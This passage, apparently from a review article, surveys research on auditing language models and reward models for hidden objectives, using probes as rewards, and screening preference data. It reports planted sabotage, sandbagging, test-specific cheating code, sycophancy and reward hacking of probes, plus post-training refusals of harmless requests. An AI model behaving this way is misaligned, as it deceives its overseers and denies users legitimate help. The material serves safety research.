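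Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that other routes through the network compensate for a component's loss. That can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. The last MLP may add about the same amount to both answers. In an invented example, component A adds 5 to every answer's score, while component B adds 1 to flattering answers and 0 to others. A gets most of the credit for the scores, but only B affects which answer scores higher. If A responds to clear writing, a person who sees how the credit is divided will conclude that the model rewards clarity and approve it, and a language model trained on the score would learn to flatter.

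In the replacement test, replacing the first layer's output is bound to have a large effect because all later layers build on it, so that effect is weak evidence of which concept the model rewards. Nadaf also used only one pair of answers for each entry in the table. The results show that credit and effect can differ, but not how often they do.

Other results in *reward-lens* show that two displays of the same model can conflict. Nadaf found directions in Skywork's activity for six concepts and measured how closely each aligned with w. "Agreement" aligned most closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for "helpfulness", and adding the "agreement" direction raised the score. In a direct test, however, Skywork strongly penalised sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear, whereas an inspector who saw only the results for "agreement" would reasonably suspect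 that the model rewards them. The test used only two pairs of answers, so it isn't conclusive. But the "confidence" and "hedging" directions raised the score by similar amounts, although the two concepts are close to opposites, so the directions may share something that isn't reflected in their names.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

Auditors can also start from the finished language model and try to work out what objective it learned. Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases. According to the documents, reward models scored answers higher if they recommended films, added needless decimal places to numbers or encouraged people to vote. The model's hidden objective was to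 do whatever reward models were said to score highly.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the same documents, which described 52 biases. They left five biases out of the later training, and the model learned to exploit those as well. This makes the objective harder to identify than a single shortcut. An auditor who notices the film recommendations still has to work out what connects them with the decimal places.

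*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. They did much better than the blinded users who judged dog-breed networks. But with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%.

Two simple ways of questioning the original model worked surprisingly well. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and 11.4% did when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. At the higher rate, 25 independent samples would contain at least one clue about 95% of the time, though an auditor would still have to recognise it. Neither technique worked on the replica, so a method's success on one model is a poor guide to its success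 on another, even when both have the same objective.

In the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined the 20 SAE features that were most active overall across their training prompts. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by giving a country's population, and also on the documents that described the biases. An auditor needs features that link such different habits. However, in the model the researchers had started from, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who relied on a description based on ordinary text might well have ignored it. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't. The SAE in the original audit had an advantage here because its training data included the invented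 documents.

Repeating the audit with people is difficult because nobody can take part again after learning the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could repeat it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. This is the best evidence here that looking inside the model helped beyond questioning it and reading its data, but the auditors were AI agents, whose mistakes sometimes differ from people's. Anthropic had also developed the agents on the same audit, which may have inflated their scores.

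### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's interests and some invent citations. None readily admits to its behaviour. An AI agent investigates a model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

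| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing an answer's opening words, with a helper model choosing them | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Without the helper model, these three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent rarely used them well. SAE features gave little benefit for any type of model. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often produced confessions to faults the model did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

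SAE features did help in some cases. One model argued against regulating AI when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs through ordinary chat, and in eight when it was given a list of active features, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation. But with either of two text-based tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. Its active features related to competitive programming, and the agent asked general questions about coding puzzles and never looked for the cheating.

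Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. In a shorter account of the project, they add that SAE lists contain many features, and the agent has to pick out the relevant ones without knowing what to look for. A person vetting a learned concept before an agent optimises for it would have the same problem.

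Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, ranging from an average of 51.3% across the tools for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. The internal tools raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type but were slightly worse than chat alone on the hardest.

Allowing ten guesses is better suited to finding leads than to deciding whether to approve a concept. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, so the benchmark measures how often faults are found but not how often sound models raise false alarms. False alarms matter for approval because an inspector who listed ten suspicions about every sound concept would soon halt development.

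### When internal tools add something

A model sometimes reveals its objective in conversation, so an auditor who finds the objective with a tool that examines the model's internals might have found it by questioning alone. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the tools' contribution from that of questioning. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation based on other facts, and some were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted 90 more.

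When explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAE features gave no reliable benefit in either case.

*Pando* suggests a reason. Gradients tended to reflect which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. An SAE feature for "red car" may be active only because the text mentions a red car, just as some saliency maps marked a hospital tag whether or not the network relied on it.

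Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the prompt, the earlier decisions and any explanation. The best achievable accuracy then rises by at most

√(I/2).

If I is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), a tool that adds 0.02 nats can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool can add almost no information when the explanation is truthful and complete.

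Some negative results may be due to the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that training had damaged them, lowering their scores for general conversation to about 86% of the original model's. The researchers trained replacements on the same rules with a gentler method and reran the audits. One tool, the logit lens, translates activity partway through the network into words. Its results improved most for the replacements whose general abilities had recovered most. *Pando* may therefore understate how well the logit lens works on undamaged models.

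Wang, Bau and Wallace then made 163 models with one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor was most successful with race biases and least successful with age biases. All three internal tools improved its results for race, but steering towards honesty made its results for age worse. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Reading that reasoning takes very little effort, so it makes sense to try it before more elaborate methods.

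### Audits that include sound models

The auditors in these studies knew that a fault existed, an advantage that someone vetting a concept before an agent optimises for it would lack. They had reason to keep searching when early searches found nothing, and to reject harmless explanations for odd behaviour. Someone checking a concept that is probably sound has to decide when to stop. The human teams were also experts. Planted faults may be unusually easy to find, because brief extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues note in *AuditBench*. A concept that a reward model learns gradually from thousands of preferences may leave no such trace.

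Including models without the flaw makes an audit test more realistic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of auditors could not reliably tell which of five models underperformed on purpose. Some suspect models had active SAE features for errors, hedging and refusals, but the paper treats these as weak evidence at best.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success with a fault that was easier to detect. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. They did not train the saboteurs to evade audits. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits,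 then had two hours to judge all five models and got every one right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two.

Coin tosses would get all five verdicts right only about 3% of the time, so the audit evidently worked on these models. But five models make a very small test of a gate. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and clearing both sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

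The AI agent's overall reports flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other, vaguer misbehaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. That would not work for a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, because no single conversation would reveal the sabotage. Auditors would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which Anthropic had not seen its auditing agents do effectively.

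## A factuality probe used as a reward

An auditor works backwards from a finished model to its objective. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did the reverse in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026). It first chose a concept, factual accuracy, then trained probes to detect it and used their scores as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model from Google.

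Looking up claims on the web is too slow and expensive to do thousands of times at every training step. But a model's internal activity often contains evidence that a claim is false even as the model outputs it, and a probe can detect that evidence using very little compute.

### From a false claim to a reward

To get labelled examples, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts that call for many facts, in fields such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice by web search. It labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided. For each unsupported claim, the researchers then told Gemma that a grader had flagged it, and asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Gemini judged 69% of the retractions successful, but only 15% of the corrections.

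The researchers trained four probes on these labels. During training, the system runs through these steps:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and one probe locates the factual claims in it.
2. Another probe, the detector, estimates the probability that each claim is false. The system selects from the claims that score at least 0.7.
3. Gemma writes 32 responses to each selected claim, each of which keeps, retracts or corrects it.
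4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the responses. From the copy's activity, a correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability p that the response succeeded.
5. Training makes responses more likely if they earned more than the average for that claim.

The reward also depends on some checks of form, which the frozen copy carries out as an ordinary text-reading judge. An illegible response earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. A well-formed correction earns p, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, a retraction earns less:

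0.65 · (p − λ),

with the bracket limited to the same range. The value of λ starts at 0 and changes at each step by 0.2 times the difference between the actual share of retractions and a target of 40%. If 60% of the responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 and retracting becomes less profitable.

The results during training show why the researchers needed this adjustment. After 60 steps, Gemma was retracting about 50% of the false claims that the detector caught and fixing only 2.6%, down from 4.2% before training. At the final step, 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. Even a perfectly accurate retraction probe could have produced a model that withdrew its mistakes without ever correcting them.

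### Checks on the probes

On held-out answers from the original Gemma, the detector had an AUC of 0.94. This means that, given one false claim and one other claim picked at random, it would score the false one higher 94% of the time.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks claims. A detector that gave every false claim 0.6 and every true claim 0.5 would have a perfect AUC, but a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of them. The researchers therefore also checked calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% probability of being false are false. They describe their probes as decently calibrated. Calibration matters even more for the reward probes, because Gemma trains on the probabilities themselves.

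The AUC of 0.94 is weak evidence about the reward because it measures the detector, which only decides what Gemma must reconsider. The correction probe has a harder task. Only about 15% of the corrections in its training data succeeded, so a probe that rejected every one would be right about 85% of the time. Both reward probes also learned from the original Gemma's responses, but training pushes Gemma to write responses that score better than those.

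The researchers also looked at which words the reward probes relied on. These probes are more elaborate than the linear ones in earlier cases. They give each word t a weight

aₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ/√d),

where kₜ is a list of d numbers calculated from the model's activity at that word, and q is a list of the same length that the probe learns. The probe then uses the weights to average a further set of numbers, vₜ, and classifies the response from the result. An attention map displays the weights. For successful responses, the weights were high on names and on the words that connected them. For a failed correction, they fell more on punctuation.

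The probe's focus on punctuation has several possible explanations. The probe may respond mainly to substance and rely on punctuation only when there is none, which would be reassuring. It may have learned that failed corrections are punctuated differently, in which case Gemma could get a higher reward by changing its punctuation. Or the full stop may carry information about the whole sentence, since the model has already processed the words before it. An inspector can't distinguish these explanations from the map, because it shows where the probe puts weight (aₜ) but not what it reads there (vₜ). An inspector would learn more by changing only the punctuation and checking whether the score moved, or by rewriting a failed correction in the style of a successful one.

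The published maps also come from the trained model's text, so nobody could have used them to reject a bad probe before it became a reward. The researchers present them as a coarse check.

People checked the labels more thoroughly. During the project, the researchers reviewed more than 500 randomly sampled examples by hand, covering both Gemini's fact-checking and its grading of responses. They repeated the web searches, checked that Gemini had marked a sensible span of text, and judged whether its label and reasoning fitted the context. They do not say how many errors they found. If all 500 had been right, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.6%, though the limit for each task would be higher because the sample covered both. The audit also tested only what the probes were supposed to learn, and a gate would need a check on what they actually learned as well.

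In the examples, "fixed" covers more than a person might expect. In one randomly chosen case, Gemma had illustrated severe bleeding with an invented road accident at a particular motorway exit. Its correction said that low blood volume usually comes from conditions such as internal bleeding or dehydration, and Gemini graded the claim as fixed. In another, Gemma replaced an invented study with the remark that numerous studies support the general idea, which Gemini also graded as fixed. Both responses improve on an invention, but someone told that a model had fixed a citation would expect the right citation. The researchers had partly foreseen this and used a stricter judge that capped the reward at 0.65 for corrections much less specific than the original claim, but the grading of the final results had no such cap.

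### What the training achieved

The researchers tested the system on 999 new prompts. For each claim that the detector flagged, Gemma wrote 32 responses. The system chose the most common action among them, such as retracting the claim, and inserted the response of that kind with the highest probe score. This reduced false claims by 58% overall. The table breaks down the reduction, with results averaged over three random seeds.

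| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained Gemma, with its responses inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the effect of the responses themselves | 7.4 | 13 |

The last row subtracts 3.1 claims that Gemma fixed or retracted and adds 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed. Fixed claims stay in the text, followed by their corrections.

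Only 10 of the 58 points therefore come from Gemma making fewer false claims by itself. The largest part comes from inserting the responses, because Gemma makes fewer false claims later in an answer that already contains corrections. Much of this effect does not need the reward. According to Goodfire, inserting responses reduced false claims by 24.9 points even with the original Gemma, and the complete system without training reduced them by about 31%. Training and the choice among 32 responses would then account for roughly 27 points. This is still a large gain, and ordinary training on the data used for the probes achieved a smaller total reduction of 39%.

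The detector worked less well in practice than its AUC might suggest. With the threshold at 0.7, 85% of the claims it flagged were false (its precision), but it flagged only 56% of all false claims (its recall). Of the false claims it flagged, Gemma fixed 22% (about one in eight of all false claims), retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

Training also removed a check on the detector's mistakes. When the detector wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept the claim about 38% of the time, but the trained Gemma almost never did. This is probably because the reward rules give credit for correcting or retracting a claim but none for keeping it. The 58% already accounts for the true claims that Gemma changed, but inspectors who had approved the detector based on its error rate would not have expected its errors to do more damage after training.

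Several results suggest that the trained Gemma did not learn other unwanted shortcuts. It made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not simply say less, although the number fell to 59.1 with inserted responses. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, except for a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, so its writing does not seem to have got worse.

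Reading whole answers revealed that in about 3% of them, an inserted response disrupted the rest of the answer, a fault these averages don't show. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, Gemma first corrected a detail and then wrote that it knew of no such case. It went on discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Goodfire has put a selection of answers from before and after training online, so outsiders can look for other faults of this kind.

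A more basic problem is that Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the outcome. Suppose Gemini tends to reject true claims about obscure people because it cannot find them on the web. The probes would learn to flag such claims, Gemma would learn to withdraw them, and Gemini would grade the result as an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that most of their labels are consistent by construction, and their manual audit is the main protection against such errors. Gemini's verdicts are probably fairly accurate because it searched the web, but nobody has checked the 58% figure with a different grader.

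The cost comparison also overstates the probes' advantage a little. The researchers estimate that the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost at least $344,064 with Gemini, about 90 times as much. (Goodfire elsewhere gives roughly $2,500 for the whole training run.) These figures leave out the labels that the probes needed. At the same price per search, the labels would cost very roughly $60,000, which covers checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 responses. With labels included, the probes would be about five or six times cheaper than Gemini for a single training run, and their advantage would grow if developers reused them.

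### Whether an approved probe stays reliable

Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to satisfy the probe without changing the behaviour it is meant to measure. Satya Benson raised this objection to Goodfire's plans in *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a short post published a few days before the results.

The frozen copy is the researchers' main safeguard. The reward probes read the copy's activity, so Gemma can raise its reward only through what it writes, not by rearranging its own activity. Gemma could still write text that misleads the copy, which the researchers tried to limit with the judges of form and a penalty for straying from the original model's style.

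Two results suggest that the probes remained reliable. In the first, the probes chose from increasing numbers of the original Gemma's responses. Gemma fixed or retracted 17% of the false claims caught when it gave a single response, and 34% when the probes chose from 256. The rate would eventually have fallen if the probes' worst errors had been concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, as happened with some of the reward models that Yano and colleagues studied. When Gemma graded the same responses in writing, the rate reached only 22%.

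The other sign is that the reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's activity as on the frozen copy's. In both cases, the system fixed or retracted about 55% of the false claims it caught. Goodfire calls this "only a first data point", which seems right. The probes read the frozen copy during training, so disguising the trained model's activity would not have increased its reward. The result therefore shows that training did not spoil the probes by accident, but it is much weaker evidence about a probe that reads the model being trained. The researchers stopped after 360 steps and accept that further optimisation could change the result.

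A student project at Stanford shows how quickly it can change. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, worked with a very small language model and arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check every answer. Their probe for correct answers had an AUC of 0.98, higher than that of Goodfire's detector. When it chose the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. They then made its score the only reward:

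| Training step | Average probe score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

An inspector who compared the two columns at step 40 would have seen a small warning, but the probe's score alone would have shown steady progress throughout. A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, showed what the probe had been rewarding. Every answer now contained at least three stock signs of careful reasoning, such as "step by step" or a numbered list, compared with 15% of answers from a model trained on correctness. Careful-sounding answers were more often right in the data the probe had learned from, but this stopped being true once the model was trained to raise the probe's score.

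This set-up is hard to compare directly with Goodfire's. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a simpler probe and no judges of form, and during training they updated the copy of the model that the probe read instead of keeping it frozen. Freezing the copy might not have prevented the failure by itself, because a frozen copy would also process the stock phrases in the text. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the program that checked answers did prevent it. A wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward, however careful it sounded. Accuracy held up, and was slightly, but not significantly, higher than with the program's result alone.

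Two other experiments from 2026 fit this pattern, though neither tests factual accuracy. According to *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, a forum post, a model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 64% to 83% when its reward combined SAE features with a check of the final answer. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a robot's controller chose actions using a score from SAE features, with no such check. It found actions with much higher scores, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, as it did with randomly chosen actions. The unmodified controller succeeded in all four. Four trials are far too few to measure the size of the effect.

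Goodfire's reward included no direct check on the truth during training, because the probes were meant to avoid that expense. Developers could still check a sample. At the researchers' price of $35 per thousand searches, having Gemini grade 200 responses every ten steps would cost about $250 over 360 steps. If the probes' scores kept rising while Gemini's grades did not, people could stop the run and withdraw their approval.

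People still disagree about whether developers should use internal signals in training at all. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research into doing so in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that developers already optimise imperfect measures of behaviour, and that some aims may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as that it should not behave well only because it knows people are watching. Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining during a run than about fixed ones, because the retraining could push the model towards activity that no probe can read. With a fixed probe, developers could probably train a new one afterwards, although Nanda stresses that nobody yet knows how well this works.

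Critics who commented on the post want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training so that the tools remain an independent test. If developers train a model against its internal signals and the bad signs disappear, the model may only have learned to hide them. One commenter replied that a reward model is little more than a probe on a network's last layer, and that training on reward models has not obviously ruined interpretability. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduces *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview with Goodfire leaders Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, by reporting their view that the techniques are immature and probably should not be used on the most advanced models yet.

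The critics' objection is weaker for factual claims than for the uses Nanda finds most promising. If Gemma learned to fool its probes about the date of a merger, a web search would still expose the error. But nobody can look up whether a model behaved well only because people were watching, so if training made a probe for that unreliable, inspectors might have no other way to find out.

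## Screening preference data by concept before training

Goodfire's researchers chose factual accuracy and built a reward around it, but preference data can introduce concepts that nobody chose. In a June 2026 Goodfire paper, Bhalla and colleagues ask whether developers can inspect a preference dataset before training and decide, concept by concept, what a model may learn from it. This process would be nearly a full inspection gate.

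### A reward as a sum of concept scores

The approach relies on the rule that training ideally multiplies an answer's starting probability π₀(y) by exp(r(y)/β). For a single prompt, training chooses new probabilities π(y) to maximise the average reward minus a penalty of strength β:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the rule, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward bundles independent concepts with scores c₁, c₂ and so on, taking logarithms gives

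log π(y) = log π₀(y) + (1/β) · (log c₁(y) + log c₂(y) + …) + constant.

Each concept has its own term, so developers can reject a concept by cancelling its term. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept.

Cancelling one concept without affecting another depends on the two being independent. Suppose that the preferred answers in a dataset use both bold type and bullet points, and the rejected ones use neither. The data then don't show how much of the preference is due to each, and an attempt to cancel "bold type" may cancel "bullet points" as well. The researchers state this assumption, and several of their experiments test what happens when it fails.

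### Searching from prompts and from answers

The researchers worked with Dolci, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI with about 260,000 prompts, each paired with a chosen and a rejected answer. They ran the data through a version of Llama-3.1-8B without preference training and recorded which SAE features were active. Because an SAE may spread one behaviour over many narrow features, they grouped related features and worked with the groups.

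One search starts from the prompts:

1. Group the features that tend to be active on the same prompts. One group might correspond to requests for taboo fiction.
2. Group the features that differ between chosen and rejected answers in similar ways across the dataset.
3. Take the prompts that most strongly activate one prompt group, and measure how much more active each answer group is in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.
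4. Subtract the average for all the other prompts.

The results are hypotheses of the form "when a prompt asks for X, the data favour answers with Y". The condition about the prompt matters for refusals, because a count over the whole dataset might show that chosen answers refuse more often, but not whether they refuse dangerous requests or harmless ones.

The other search starts from a group of answer features, such as those for religious teaching, and looks for parts of the dataset that favour or penalise those features. The researchers defined these parts by sorting the pairs into 512 clusters by which features appeared in either answer, regardless of which answer was chosen. If they had sorted by the difference between the two answers, the clusters would have shown strong preferences simply because of how they were made.

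Each pair then gets a score u for the feature group. This is the share of the group's features that are active only in the chosen answer, minus the share active only in the rejected one. The effect for a cluster is

Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u outside it).

Each cluster has to be compared with the rest of the data because chosen answers may be longer, which gives every feature more chances to appear in them. In an invented example, the features for refusal average 0.05 outside a cluster and 0.01 inside it. If length alone explains the 0.05, the cluster discourages refusals, although comparing its 0.01 with zero would suggest that it slightly favours them.

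For the second search, the researchers also ran a split-half check. They divided the pairs into odd and even rows, recalculated each effect in both halves, and dropped any combination whose effect changed sign. This filter is weak by itself, because an effect due to chance would have the same sign in both halves about half the time, and 512 clusters and 814 feature groups give more than 400,000 combinations. The default ranking is stricter. It uses the smaller of the two effects, so a combination has to be strong in both halves to reach the top. Neither step protects against a quirk that comes from a single source of data, since examples from that source fall into both halves.

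### What the user sees

An interactive viewer shows the results. Its maps plot the groups and clusters as points, and selecting a point brings up a written summary, sample prompts, and the answer features that the data most favour or penalise there. A separate panel ranks the strongest combinations in the dataset.

To summarise each cluster of pairs, a language model reads 50 prompts, each cut to its last 600 characters, and writes a title, a description and some keywords. It does not read the answers, even though the researchers built the clusters from them, so a user who relied on the title alone could misjudge what the pairs have in common. The written labels also have the usual weaknesses of SAE descriptions, but the statistics don't use the labels.

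To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. They then compared the model's answers before and after training. For the search from answer features, the predicted changes in feature activity matched the real ones with an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). For the search from prompts, R² was 0.58. They expected this lower figure because a prompt group often covers only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

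An R² of 0.9 is strong evidence that the search can predict which features will become more or less active. But the researchers used the same SAE to make and check the predictions, so a feature with a misleading description would have counted as a success whenever its activity moved as predicted. They also took the test prompts from Dolci.

### The faults in Dolci

The search from answer features revealed many pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. After preference training, the model did give harmful answers more often on standard safety tests. The search from prompts found four narrower faults:

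- **Flattery about physics.** Asked about the double-slit experiment, the chosen answer praises the question and assures the user of being on the right track. The rejected answer goes straight to the physics.
- **Questionable fan fiction.** Some prompts ask for comic stories in which a character's flatulence kills fish. The chosen answers tell the story and the rejected ones decline.
- **Recognising test data.** The chosen answers discuss well-known research datasets in detail, which could help a model to recognise the tests that people use to evaluate it.
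- **Invented links.** On sensitive topics such as stigma, the chosen answers include web addresses, and the trained model produced many that did not work.

None of these is as simple as its name suggests. In one example, a user complains that nobody explains what a photon is. The chosen answer flatters the user but also promises a clear physical definition, while the rejected answer gives a one-sentence definition and then explains why that was a good answer. Someone could reasonably prefer the chosen answer despite the flattery. Another inspector might have seen nothing wrong with the fan fiction and objected to the refusals instead.

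### Four ways to reject a concept

Once developers have decided that a model should not learn a concept, they can intervene at four points:

- **Filter the data.** They remove pairs in which the concept seems to explain the preference, or only the words that express it.
- **Shape the reward.** They subtract the concept's score from the reward.
- **Steer the activity.** During training, they push the model's internal activity towards the concept. The preferred answers then already seem likely, so the model has less reason to change. They stop pushing once training is over.
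- **Prompt for it.** They add an instruction such as "use emoji liberally" to the training prompts, so that the model can attribute the emoji to the instruction. They leave the instruction out afterwards. This is known as inoculation prompting.

The arithmetic of reward shaping is easiest to see in DPO, where the loss for each pair is

−log σ(m + λ · (s⁺ − s⁻)).

Reward shaping scales each preference pair's effect on the model by a factor of 1 − σ(m + λ · (s⁺ − s⁻)), where m measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen answer, s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept's scores on the chosen and rejected answers, λ sets the strength of the correction, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start m is 0, so the factor is 0.5 without a correction. It drops to 0.12 if the chosen answer shows more of the unwanted concept and the correction is +2, and rises to 0.88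 if the rejected answer shows more of it and the correction is −2. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen examples that oppose a concept as well as weaken those that favour it, whereas filtering can only remove examples.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a close relative of steering. It removes a concept from the model's activity during training instead of adding it. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept, and h is the model's activity, the simplest way to do this is to replace h with

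h − (h · v) · v,

which leaves nothing in the direction v. The model then has to learn the task without using that direction. Steering, by contrast, leaves the concept available and tries to change how much of the reward it accounts for. Both methods depend on somebody having chosen the right direction. If v also carried part of a wanted concept, ablation would block that too. According to Bhalla and colleagues, earlier studies of such methods, including this one, mostly used small artificial datasets with planted correlations, so they are weaker evidence about a dataset whose faults nobody knows in advance.

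Bhalla and colleagues also began with planted faults. They rewrote about 5% of the training data to encourage a trait, such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, and then tried to block it. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although filtering out single words was less reliable for broad traits than for the goblin habit. The methods can therefore work when people know exactly what to reject and have clean examples of it.

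### Formatting habits that come as a bundle

The researchers then tested five habits that the model did pick up from Dolci: bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and long dashes. These suit an experiment because a simple text search can count them. In each run, they tried to block one habit and measured all five.

Removing whole words or phrases and reshaping the reward worked best overall, usually with little loss of general ability. But nearly every method also reduced habits it was not aimed at. For example, the linear probe for each habit had an AUC of at least 0.94 on held-out test data, and its training included examples of one other habit to ignore. In use, it still behaved more like a general detector of decorated text. The "bold type" probe also removed tables, which an inspector who approved it based on its test score would not have expected.

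SAE features were more selective but removed less of the target. The researchers suggest that an SAE splits "bold type" into several features, perhaps one for each file format, so blocking a single feature leaves the others in place. Developers had to choose between a tool that removed too much and one that removed too little. This choice matters mainly if they want to keep some of the five habits, such as using tables.

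### Restoring refusals

The researchers tested refusals in four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained the largest on a different preference dataset, so the problem is not limited to Dolci. The table shows the share of harmful answers on safety tests, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The results for each method are from the best setting they tried.

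| Model | Before preference training | After | With filtering | With steering | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 5.9% / 82.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 9.4% / 91.6% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 11.6% / 99.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
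| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 8.8% / 98.8% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful answers in every model, and Bhalla and colleagues consider it the most consistent method. Preference training had made all four models more willing to answer harmless requests, but reward shaping left three of them less willing than they had been before preference training. With reward shaping, Olmo 3 7B declined about one harmless request in five.

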